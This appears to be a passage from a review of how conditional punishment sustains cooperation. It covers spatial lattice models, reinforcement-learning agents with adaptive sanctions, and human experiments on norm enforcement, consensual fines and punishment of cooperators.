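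Population averages also obscure local failures. If ten cooperators on a lattice of a million sites become defectors, the overall share of cooperators falls by a thousandth of a percentage point and the fine hardly changes. In Perc and Szolnoki's model, nearby punishers would already be responding. In the model of Ke and colleagues with θ = 1, punishment intensity would not change in a country where half the population cooperates 90% of the time and the other half 10%, because cooperation and defection are exactly balanced overall.

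A global signal can also waste punishment. If punishers in Perc and Szolnoki's model reduced their activity only when defectors had stopped spreading everywhere, a single conversion to defection anywhere on the lattice would keep every active punisher from doing so. On a large lattice, some conversion happens in almost every round until defectors are nearly gone. Punishers would therefore stay active long after defectors had stopped spreading near them, and would lose the saving that the rule was designed to achieve.

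Chen, Sasaki and colleagues compared the two kinds of signal most directly, by running their policy on the lattice with each. The institution established full cooperation more readily when it used each group's own share of cooperators than when it used the population's. The researchers explain that an average over a large area matches conditions in few of the places within it. The lattice runs support this explanation, since the change from scattered islands to solid clusters happens one neighbourhood at a time. With a global signal, the institution would keep paying rewards inside the first solid cluster until half of the lattice cooperated, although fines would work better there.

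Lin and Weitz (2019) found a similar difference in a resource model. When simulated players interacted only with their neighbors, cooperation advanced in wave fronts and formed clusters, patterns that an equation for the population's average cannot represent. A city council that saw only the average would notice such a front late, as a slow change, and could not tell which streets it had reached.

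## Artificial learners that adjust their own sanctions

In nearly all the models so far, a strategy spreads because players copy someone who earns more. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that tries out actions, records the rewards and shifts towards actions that bring more reward over time, without copying others. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes imitation as looking outward and reinforcement learning as learning from consequences. Two studies from 2026 combine such agents with sanctions that vary with the situation. In both, a fixed formula sets the sanctions, so no agent chooses whether to punish. The agents learn how to play the game and, in one study, which actions count as defection and how serious they are.

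### Punishing less when punishment fails

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, call their method APC. Each agent applies it separately to every other agent it can observe:

1. The agent trains a neural network to predict which of the other agent's possible actions would hurt its own reward most. The network gives each action a probability, and more harmful actions get higher ones.
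2. An action counts as defection if its probability is above the average for all possible actions. The intensity w of the punishment is that probability divided by the highest one, so the most harmful action gets w = 1.
3. The agent divides time into windows and measures how often the other agent defects in each. Punishment failed in a window if defection did not fall from the window before, or stayed very close to its past average. Windows with almost no defection never count as failures.
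4. The probability of punishing a defection is 1 minus the share of past windows in which punishment failed.

An agent that punishes pays wγ, and its target loses wβ. Fines and costs apply to each act and are not divided by four.

Against an opponent that always defects, the agent punishes with certainty for three windows, because the first two count as successes by default. The probability of punishing then falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Over 100 windows, the agent punishes about as much as it would in seven windows of punishing with certainty.

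The formula depends on whether defection fell, but not on whether the agent punished. Once the probability is low, the agent leaves most defections unpunished, and windows without punishment still count as failures of punishment. Partial success can also count as failure. If fines cut an opponent's defections from 100% to a steady 40%, every later window at 40% lowers the probability. The probability also recovers slowly because all past windows have equal weight. After 20 failures, ten consecutive successes raise it to only one third.

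The scaling of intensity works better. In a public goods game with partial contributions, a player who contributed nothing was punished at intensity 1, one who contributed 0.1 at 0.79, one who contributed 0.2 at 0.70, and a full contributor at 0. The network learned from rewards alone to punish smaller contributions more. But it measures harm to the punisher's own reward, so an agent would also punish an action that helped the group at that agent's expense.

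### When contributing pays

Tang and colleagues first analysed the public goods game with five players and r = 3, where a defector saves 0.4 by not contributing. If all four partners impose the full fine β on a defector, contributing gives the higher payoff when 4β exceeds 0.4, or β exceeds 0.1. The cost γ of punishing does not affect this comparison because an agent bears it whether or not it contributes. Defectors in this game also punish other defectors, whereas on the lattice only contributors do, which is why groups full of defectors are so hard to convert there.

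In simulations with fines and costs from 0 to 1.4, all learners cooperated at every cost once β reached 0.3. At β = 0.2, they all cooperated only when the cost was 0.4 or less, although the theory predicts cooperation at that β whatever the cost. Tang and colleagues still call the results highly consistent with their theory, and attribute the failures to weak deterrence combined with costs that hinder learning.

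The adaptive probability may also contribute. The proof assumes that agents always punish. If they punish with probability q, the fine has to exceed 0.1/q, so a fine of 0.2 is too small when agents punish less than half of the time. If defection falls slowly early in training, it could push q below one half.

### Four test games and seven rivals

Tang and colleagues then tested APC in four games in which agents move around a grid. They set the fine equal to the cost in each game.

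| Game | Agents and map | The dilemma | β = γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 2 on 5 × 5 | Any coin earns 1 point, but taking one of the partner's colour costs the partner 2 | 1.1 |
| Snowdrift | 4 on 8 × 8 | Clearing a pile of snow gives everyone 6 points and costs the clearer 4 | 2.1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 on 8 × 8 | A stag gives 10 shared points but takes two hunters; a hare gives a lone hunter 1 | 0.4 |
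| Foraging | 12 on 10 × 10 | Special agents can take forbidden berries worth 4 points instead of 3, which permanently cuts the value of common berries to 1 | 0.7 |

The fines roughly cancel the gain from defecting. In the Coin Game, taking the partner's coin earns 1 and incurs 1.1 in fines. In Foraging, a forbidden berry is worth one point more than a common one, so at least two witnesses are needed to make it the worse choice.

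Four of the seven rival methods were general learning algorithms with punishment added as an optional action: IA2C, a standard independent learner; LOLA, in which each agent accounts for the others' learning; SI, which rewards agents for influencing others; and D3C, in which agents mix their rewards. Two more, LPOLA and CNM, give agents a bonus for punishing. The last, RL Punish, trains a separate network to choose whom to punish so as to maximize the group's total reward.

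APC performed best in all four games, over five training runs each. D3C also solved the Coin Game, but more slowly, and it did worse than IA2C in Foraging. The bonuses backfired in the Coin Game, where agents trained with CNM learned to punish every action and stopped collecting coins. Tang and colleagues show the other methods' results only as learning curves, and give scores only for APC and two reduced versions of it.

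| Group reward | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APC | 24.63 | 119.62 | 18.96 | 439.28 |
| APC that always punishes defection | 24.62 | 119.46 | 18.96 | 438.76 |
| APC with an untrained predictor | 0.01 | 31.80 | 0.01 | 60.65 |

The adaptive probability, which makes the method a test of past effectiveness as a trigger for punishment, changes the reward by less than 0.2% in every game. Tang and colleagues explain that the agents learn to avoid fines, so few defections remain to punish. The reward also counts only points from the game, not fines or costs, so it would not show any saving in them.

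The evidence that the trigger has an effect comes from matches against programmed opponents, in which APC agents punished persistent defectors less and less often, while agents without the adaptive probability kept punishing them. Tang and colleagues did not report how much the APC agents saved by punishing less.

The gains over competing methods therefore come from the trained predictor and from punishment that agents cannot refuse. A fairer comparison would give a competing method the same predictor and let its agents choose whether to act on the predictions.

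### A penalty that costs nobody anything

*LMFPPO-UBP*, by a team at Guizhou University, uses the square lattice with groups of five. Each of the 40,000 players observes its own last choice, the number of cooperators among its four neighbours, the neighbours' average choice, and the share of cooperators on the whole lattice. The neighbours' average adds no information, since it is the number of cooperators divided by four. A neural network turns these observations into a probability of contributing. The published algorithm trains one network for all players, so they differ only in what they observe.

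A defector with n cooperating neighbours loses

p × n

in every round, on top of its income from its five groups. Cooperators neither pay nor decide anything, and the team describes the penalty as an institutional rule. At p = 0.5, the default, a lone defector among cooperators loses 2, the same as it would lose to steady punishers with β = 0.4 in the standard scaling.

The simulations covered r from 2.0 to 6.0. The table compares the simulated thresholds for cooperation with a simple calculation. A player who contributes in all five groups gives up 5 and gets r back, so contributing gives a higher payoff than defecting when r is greater than 5 − pn.

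| Penalty strength p | Simulated threshold | Break-even r with two cooperating neighbours | Break-even r with four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

For any r between the value in the last column and 5, full cooperation and full defection are both stable, because a defector with no cooperating neighbours is not punished. The simulated thresholds are slightly above the values for two cooperating neighbours, which fits a population where about half the players contribute when learning starts.

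The starting pattern had little effect on the outcome. At p = 0.5 and r = 4.5, the population reached full cooperation within 30 iterations from a random start, from a lattice split into two halves, and from one made up entirely of defectors. At r = 4.0, it ended in full defection from all three. The run that began with only defectors first rose to about 55% cooperation, probably because an untrained network chooses almost at random, which erases the starting pattern.

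At p = 1.1, everybody cooperated at r = 3.0 and nobody did at r = 3.1. The team attributes this to excessive punishment distorting the payoffs. A simpler explanation is that both outcomes are stable at these values and which one occurred was down to chance.

The transition at p = 0.5 is also less sharp than a single threshold suggests. Over 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the share of cooperators was 12–36% at r = 4.1, 44–72% at r = 4.2 and 87–100% at r = 4.3. Every trial reached full cooperation at r = 4.4 and above.

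At r = 4.3, the penalised learners reached full cooperation in about 20 iterations, while the same learners without the penalty all defected. Players who imitated neighbours settled at about 68% cooperation, and players using Q-learning, an older method that keeps a table of scores for each action, settled at about 45%. Neither group faced the penalty, so the comparison does not show that the new learners are better at cooperating.

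At r = 4.0 the penalised learners all defect, whereas imitators without any punishment keep some cooperators alive above r = 3.74 at the usual noise level, as Perc and Szolnoki note. Imitators benefit from clustering because a player at a border compares its income with a neighbour's. A learner that looks only at the effect of its own choice gets back r for contributing 5, wherever it stands. Much of the penalty thus makes up for lost spatial reciprocity. This is a weakness of the algorithm and not of learning in general, since Zheng and colleagues review a lattice study in which Q-learners that observed their neighbours needed a lower r than imitators to cooperate.

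### Which way the triggers point

When defectors keep winning, Tang and colleagues' agents punish less often, whereas cooperators in the 2012 lattice model impose heavier fines after each loss. Unlike the lattice players, the learning agents avoid losing payoff on fines that achieve nothing, but they mostly leave a defector alone if it holds out long enough.

The two rules also differ once punishment has stopped defection. On the lattice, punishing activity fades to zero, so a new defector goes unpunished until it has converted another player. An APC agent whose past punishments worked keeps a high probability of punishing, so it is likely to punish the first offence. It loses no payoff by keeping that probability high while nobody defects.

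In *LMFPPO-UBP*, as with the majority-triggered fine, a defector's penalty is largest when it is surrounded by cooperators, but for a different reason. Lee and colleagues' responsive punishers raise their own rate and bear twice the cost. In *LMFPPO-UBP*, each cooperating neighbour deducts the same p from the defector, so the total grows only with the number of cooperating neighbours. This is steady punishment by every cooperator, at no cost to the punishers.

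The team writes that defectors at the frontier face the maximum penalty, but a defector on a straight border has only one cooperating neighbour and loses 0.5, while a lone defector inside a cluster of cooperators loses 2.

When punishment has no cost, there is also no reason to punish defectors less where they dominate, since Lee and colleagues' argument for doing so rests on the cost to punishers. A flat penalty of 1 on every defector, about the penalty a defector receives at p = 0.5 with two cooperating neighbours, would make contributing worthwhile above r = 4 from any starting state, so full defection would no longer be stable there.

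### Punishment that nobody can refuse

Punishing costs nothing in *LMFPPO-UBP*, so a cooperator who never punishes has no advantage over one who does. The second-order free-rider problem therefore does not arise, and the results do not show whether players would volunteer to punish at their own expense.

Punishment does have a cost in Tang and colleagues' model, but second-order free-riding is absent there too. The formula makes every agent punish, so an agent cannot learn to contribute and leave the fining to others. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, observe that many studies of punishment leave it out in this way.

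An earlier study, *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), shows how much it matters which players lose payoff by punishing others. Q-learners on a 100 × 100 lattice played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Each round, a cooperator punished all its defecting neighbours with probability 0.2 and lost payoff for each one punished. Defectors never punished, so an agent could avoid this loss only by defecting.

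Without punishment, about 47% of the players cooperated. When each act of punishment cost 0.4, fines of up to 0.62 reduced cooperation to almost zero, while fines of 0.63 or more led to a high level of cooperation. Zhao and colleagues also found hysteresis. At a fine of 1, the level of cooperation at a given cost depended on whether the cost had been rising or falling.

Tang and colleagues' agents reached full cooperation at punishment costs as high as 1.4 because defectors bore the costs too, so the costs gave no agent a reason to defect. The rival agents come closest to testing the second-order problem because they could choose whether to punish, and most never learned to do so usefully. But they also had no trained predictor to identify defection, so they could have failed because punishing was costly or because it was hard to target.

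## How people condition punishment in experiments

Unlike the learning agents, people can refuse to punish, and in some experiments more than a third do. Those who punish differ in what triggers them to do so, and some of these triggers resemble those in the lattice models.

### Norm enforcers and conformists

In *Do descriptive social norms drive peer punishment*, Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2021) recruited 999 Americans online and paired them at random for a single prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earned 18 points each and two defectors 16. A defector who met a cooperator earned 25 and the cooperator earned 9, so defecting gained a player 7 points whatever the partner did. Each player could then assign up to 10 deduction points to a defecting partner, losing 1 point for every 3 the partner lost, so γ/β was one third. Players could not punish cooperators.

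Participants decided in advance how many points to assign in a range of situations, each describing a reference group of 50 people who had played the game earlier. For 498 participants, the situations varied in how many people in the reference group had cooperated. For the other 501, they varied in how severely the group had punished defectors. The reference group had no effect on anyone's earnings, so participants who punished harder when the group did could not have been hoping for its help.

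In the first experiment 36% of participants never punished, and in the second 45%. The table divides up the rest.

| As the figure for the reference group rose, participants | Reference group's cooperation | Reference group's punishment |
|---|---|---|
| punished more | 33.7% (norm enforcers) | 45.5% (conformists) |
| punished the same | 30.2% | 32.4% |
| punished less | 19.5% | almost nobody |
| followed some other pattern | about 17% | about 22% |

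Norm enforcers assigned 1.6 punishment points on average when fewer than 5% of the reference group had cooperated, and 6.3 when more than 95% had. Conformists assigned 0.8 points when the others had assigned none and 6.5 when the others had assigned 10, and many of them copied the group's average exactly.

Norm enforcers resemble the responsive punishers under Lee and colleagues' majority rule, and conformists resemble proportional punishers. The people who punished less as cooperation spread followed something like the minority rule. Each of these triggers therefore resembles how some people punish, but none describes most people. Norm enforcers made up about 22% of participants in one experiment, and conformists made up 25% in another.

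The reasons for conditioning punishment must also differ. On the lattice, a punisher gains by fining alongside others because they all fine the same defector. In this experiment, people adjusted their fines to others' behaviour although it changed nobody's payoff.

Among cooperators who punished at a constant rate, the most common choice was to spend 8 points, which left both the cooperator (9 − 8) and the defector (25 − 24) with 1 point from the game. These participants apparently wanted to remove the defector's advantage, a motive that none of the triggers considered so far captures.

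Li, Molleman and van Dolder then built a model in which 100 agents meet at random and cooperate if they believe that more than half of the population punishes. Norm enforcers punish when they believe that most others cooperate, and conformists punish when they believe that most others punish. With 30% of agents punishing unconditionally, adding only norm enforcers made cooperation durable but slow to emerge. Adding only conformists made it emerge quickly, but it kept collapsing. With both types, cooperation emerged quickly and lasted. Agents never change their punishment type in this model, so the second-order problem cannot arise.

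With the shares observed in the first experiment, the model does not predict lasting cooperation when error rates are small. Lasting cooperation would require the share of unconditional punishers plus half the combined share of norm enforcers and conformists to exceed 50%. About 19% of participants punished unconditionally and 36% never punished, so even if everyone else were a norm enforcer or a conformist, the sum would reach only about 42%.

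However, the assumption that people cooperate only if more than half of the others punish may be too strict. Participants in the two experiments assigned an average of 2.7 and 2.5 deduction points across all situations. That would reduce a defector's payoff by 8.0 or 7.4 points, slightly more than the 7 gained by defecting.

An earlier brain-imaging study also found that people punish more when others cooperate. In *Effect of Cooperation Level of Group on Punishment for Non-Cooperators*, Kodaka, Takahashi and colleagues (2012) showed 17 men three fictional people contributing up to 10,000 yen each to a public building. The men could fine the lowest contributor nothing, the amount that person had held back, or four times that amount. Fines averaged 4,740 yen when the other two had given at least 5,000, and 1,772 yen when they had given less. Offenders in the more cooperative groups received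 larger fines even though they had given several times as much as offenders in the less cooperative ones. A region of the men's right prefrontal cortex was also more active when they judged the more cooperative groups. The sample was small, and the gap between the offender's contribution and the others' also varied, which Kodaka and colleagues acknowledge may have caused the difference.

People also conform in the kind of punishment they choose. Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, asked 314 adults in Quebec how they would react to incidents such as a parent swearing at a daycare centre. Participants could do nothing, gossip about the offender, avoid the offender or confront the offender, and at first they chose to do nothing in 73% of cases. They then saw other people's answers to new incidents,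 and 68% of these answers were the same type of punishment. When participants judged the first incidents again, they chose that type more often than before, although the examples had concerned different violations. The scenarios were hypothetical and 293 of the participants were women, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other groups or to punishment that requires a sacrifice from the punisher.

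*If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly* (Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2013) compared severe and mild fines in experiments based on the snowdrift game, a dilemma in which cooperating is the better reply to a defector. Severe fines were not necessarily more effective, even when they cost the punisher the same as mild ones. They had clear benefits only where people would hardly ever cooperate without sanctions. The apparent conflict with the majority rule, which doubles fines where cooperators are common, may arise because the experiments compared conditions that made cooperation more or less likely overall, whereas the majority rule compares neighbourhoods within one game.

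### Punishing people who can hit back

Participants in the experiments of Li, Molleman and van Dolder met once and could not take revenge, whereas people in daily life may meet again and retaliate. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) collected 1,507 reports of norm violations from 257 Dutch adults over two weeks. People gossiped about the offender in 44.1% of the cases analysed, confronted them in 35.4% and avoided them in 34.8%. When people were present at the violation, they confronted the offender about as often as they gossiped.

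Participants were more likely to confront an offender when the violation had harmed them personally, when they valued the offender, and when they had more power than the offender. When they judged the violation to be more serious, they were less likely to confront the offender and more likely to gossip about or avoid them. Molho and colleagues attribute this to the risk of retaliation, since someone who has done something very wrong may also be willing to strike back.

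A field experiment with passengers, *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, found that between 14% and 15% of people punished the violator directly, whether the violation was large or small. Passengers did, however, report stronger negative emotions about the large violation.

The people in these two studies did not confront offenders more often when the offence was worse, whereas the punishers in Perc and Szolnoki's model raise their fines with every new loss to defectors. People's usual alternative to confrontation was gossip, which takes little effort and carries less risk, but none of the lattice models includes it.

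### Requiring agreement before a fine takes effect

Modellers have made punishment depend on a quorum or on a threshold number of other punishers. Experimenters have imposed similar requirements on people. Casari and Luini (2009), in *Cooperation under alternative punishment institutions*, had 240 students in Siena play a public goods game in groups of five that changed every period. Each student received 20 tokens per period, and r was 2. After ten periods without punishment came ten in which a student could pay 1 token to take 3 from another, up to seven times per target. The experiment compared three rules:

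| Rule | Average contribution (of 20) | Earnings, first period with punishment | Earnings, last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member punishes independently | 4.46 | 57 | 80 |
| Members punish in turn and see the points assigned so far | 4.38 | 53 | 78 |
| A fine applies only if at least two members request it | 8.46 | 85 | 113 |

Earnings are scaled so that the last period without punishment equals 100. Only groups under the agreement rule earned more than before punishment was available.

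Under that rule, a failed request cost nothing, and the target never learned of it. The rule blocked fewer than one in ten requests to punish students who gave nothing, but more than seven in ten requests to punish those who gave over 15 tokens. It therefore worked mainly by protecting contributors. Two of the four sessions under this rule accounted for most of the increase in contributions, so the average may overstate what a typical group would gain.

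Having students punish in turn tests whether they take account of other punishers. Students who could see how many points a target had already received punished about as much as those who could not, and the total points that free-riders received varied just as widely. Casari and Luini infer that people get satisfaction from punishing and do not aim at a particular total. Alternatively, some students may have copied the earlier punishers while others left the punishment to them, so that the two responses cancelled out. This is plausible because the American sample included conformists.

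In *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game*, Van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens (2017) varied how many people had to agree to a punishment and how accurately they saw each other's contributions. In Utrecht, 252 participants played in changing groups of six with r = 2.4, contributing either all of their 20 points or nothing. An act of punishment cost 2 points and took 6 from the person punished. In half of the sessions, each player had a 20% chance of seeing another's contribution as a defection, or a defection as a contribution. The table shows how much cooperation (in percentage points) and earnings per period changed compared with the same game without punishment.

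| Punishers needed | Cooperation, accurate view | Cooperation, 20% errors | Earnings, accurate view | Earnings, 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +42 | +30 | +2.9 | −1.7 |
| 2 | +71 | −3 | +12.6 | −2.6 |
| 3 | +77 | +4 | +16.9 | −1.3 |

When players saw contributions accurately, requiring more punishers to agree raised both cooperation and earnings. When they saw contributions with errors, the agreement rules did no better than having no punishment, and punishment lowered earnings under every rule.

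The errors themselves do not explain this collapse. A defector in this game saves 12 points by not contributing. Van Miltenburg and colleagues calculate that if three group members try to punish everyone who looks like a defector, a defector expects to lose 10.8 points more than a contributor when one punisher is enough, 12.5 when two must agree and 9.1 when three must. With four such members, the differences are 14.4, 16.7 and 16.7, all larger than the 12 points saved. Agreement rules should therefore have deterred defectors at least as well as individual punishment if enough people had kept punishing, but most did not. Under both agreement rules, participants were about 70 percentage points less likely to punish an apparent defector with errors than without.

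The published results come from sessions in which a rule was the first punishment rule used. Each rule had only two such sessions with accurate views and two with errors, so one unusually cooperative session could shift the results considerably. Results also differ across experiments. In an earlier study of groups of four, van Miltenburg and co-authors found that contributions and earnings fell as more people had to agree to a punishment, because hardly anybody punished contributors and the rule mostly blocked fines on defectors. Ambrus and Greiner, whose design was closest to the one with six players, found that an agreement rule raised cooperation both with and without errors.

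Unreliable punishment also does harm when no agreement is needed. In *The cost of noise*, Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022) found that as punishment became more random, contributions fell and punishment efforts grew, leaving gains 45% lower than in a control without noise.

### People on fixed networks

The lattice models also depend on players copying better-paid neighbours and thereby forming clusters of cooperators. Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues tested this without punishment in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012). They placed 1,229 people either on a square lattice or on a network in which some players had many more neighbours than others. Cooperation reached the same level on both, comparable to that in unstructured populations. Participants responded to what their neighbours did, not to how much those neighbours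 earned, and cooperated more readily if they and many of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round.

If people ignore what their neighbours earn, a cooperator's higher payoff than neighbouring defectors at the border does not directly affect who switches strategy. That would undermine the explanation of every lattice result in the earlier sections, including the gatekeepers and the majority rule. Punishment could still work by making defection unprofitable for the defector.

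People on fixed networks cooperate when the benefit of cooperating outweighs the total cost of cooperating with all neighbours, which is a strict condition. Li, Jusup and colleagues (2018) asked in *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments* whether punishment could relax it. According to Hokkaido University's summary of the study, *Is punishment as effective as we think*, defectors prevailed in a group whose members met new opponents in each of 50 rounds. Clusters of cooperators survived in a second group, whose members kept the same opponents. A third group also kept the same opponents but could punish them, which did not increase cooperation.

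Punishment made cooperators less likely to be next to each other, lowered income per round and reduced the advantage of cooperating. The damage was greater when people had more neighbours. Li, Jusup and colleagues attribute the damage to the psychological effects of being punished, which override the rational response that models assume. One of the researchers suggests that punishment is common in real life because a dominant side can use it without provoking retaliation. The team also warns against extending the results far beyond the laboratory.

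The experiment is strong evidence that letting people punish freely on a network will not reproduce the lattice result. It is weaker evidence against adaptive punishment, because participants chose when to punish and nobody asked them to stop once defectors had stopped spreading.

In *Monitoring and punishment networks in a common-pool resource dilemma*, Shreedhar, Tavoni and Marchiori (2018) varied who could observe and punish whom among people sharing a resource. The complete network, in which everyone could watch and punish everyone else, was the least efficient because its members punished most. Participants fined heavy users in every network, but in well-connected networks with mutual links they also punished more of the people who had behaved well.

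*Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks* (Bond, 2019) analysed a set of laboratory experiments as a network of contacts. Cooperation spread from person to person in every version of the game, and its influence lasted for more rounds and reached further when punishment cost the punisher little and the target a lot.

Some modellers have dropped the lattice and made their agents more realistic. Battu (2021), in *Evolution of altruistic punishments among heterogeneous conditional cooperators*, simulated agents who contribute if enough others do, and found that punishment could evolve without any spatial structure. The model assumes that people who contribute more readily also punish more readily. But Casari and Luini found that the amount students contributed before punishment became available poorly predicted how they punished.

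### People who punish cooperators

Most of the lattice models so far let only cooperators punish and only defectors receive fines, but people in experiments also punish high contributors. In Casari and Luini's experiment, 8.7% of punishments hit the highest contributor in the group, and 38% of the students did this at least once. Revenge explains some of it. Students who had received no punishment in the previous period targeted the highest contributor in 1.8% of cases, compared with 7.0% for those who had received eight or more points. Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024) found a strong tendency towards mutual exploitation and punishment between pairs of people in four rural Colombian communities (*Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*).

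Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, found that group members often punished cooperators, and that giving only a central punisher the power to punish stopped this but did not increase cooperation.

Punishment of cooperators is a problem for the lattice models because it can cancel the effect of fines on defectors. In *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, Szolnoki and Perc (2017) started with the usual game of pure cooperators, ordinary defectors and punishers, and added defectors who fine cooperators. Both kinds of punishment have the same fine β and cost γ, in the standard scaling.

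If punishers face only punishing defectors, each side fines the other equally. On a straight border at r = 3.0, a punisher then earns 1.6 more than the defector opposite, while at a corner it earns 2 less. These differences are the same as without punishment, whatever β and γ are. This fits the simulations, in which punishers could not survive against punishing defectors alone at r = 3.0, whatever the fine or cost.

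Ordinary defectors change the result because they don't punish. They avoid the payoff loss from punishing, so near cooperators they earn more than punishing defectors and take territory from them. But they also can't retaliate against punishers. At β = 0.8 and γ = 0.3, a punisher on a straight border leads an ordinary defector by 2.5, compared with 1.6 against a punishing defector. At a corner, it trails by 0.75 instead of 2. In the simulations, a thin layer of ordinary defectors formed around a cluster of punishers. The layer expanded into the territory of the punishing defectors, and the punishers followed. A small cluster with such a layer grew until punishers filled the lattice, while a much larger cluster without one shrank.

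Second-order free-riding, which usually weakens punishment, here weakens the wrong kind of punishment. The mechanism has several conditions:

- **Low synergy.** At r = 3.8, where cooperators survive unaided, it is hardly necessary. Punishing defectors survived there only in a tiny region where punishment cost almost nothing.
- **Moderately expensive punishment.** If γ is small, ordinary defectors save too little to displace punishing ones. Then ordinary defectors, punishing defectors and punishers coexist in a cycle, or punishing defectors win. If γ is too high compared with β, defectors win.
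- **A large lattice.** Punishers barely survived the early rounds at a side of 800, and near some transitions even 6,000 was too small for a random start.
- **Fixed neighbours.** The effect does not occur in a well-mixed population.

The cost of punishment does not by itself rule out the mechanism, since several experiments used γ/β of one third, close to the 0.375 at which the small cluster took over the lattice. But the mechanism requires players to copy higher earners along a border, which Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' participants did not do, and experimental populations are far smaller than the lattices it needs.

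Ohdaira (2026), in *Probabilistic punishment proportional to the payoff difference*, offers a reply that does not depend on a layer of defectors. Cooperators, defectors and players who stay out of the game all punish, with a probability that grows with the difference between their own payoff and the opponent's average. On regular, random and scale-free networks, players gained no evolutionary advantage from punishing cooperators, and cooperators always came out ahead. Some behavioural evidence also supports this trigger, since many constant punishers in the American sample chose exactly the fine that equalised incomes.

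Both models sort players into fixed types, but real punishers do not fit these types well. The Siena students who punished a top contributor at least once aimed 35% of their punishments at the highest contributor in the group and 46% at the lowest. In the 2017 model, such a student would have to be a punishing cooperator in one round and a punishing defector in the next.
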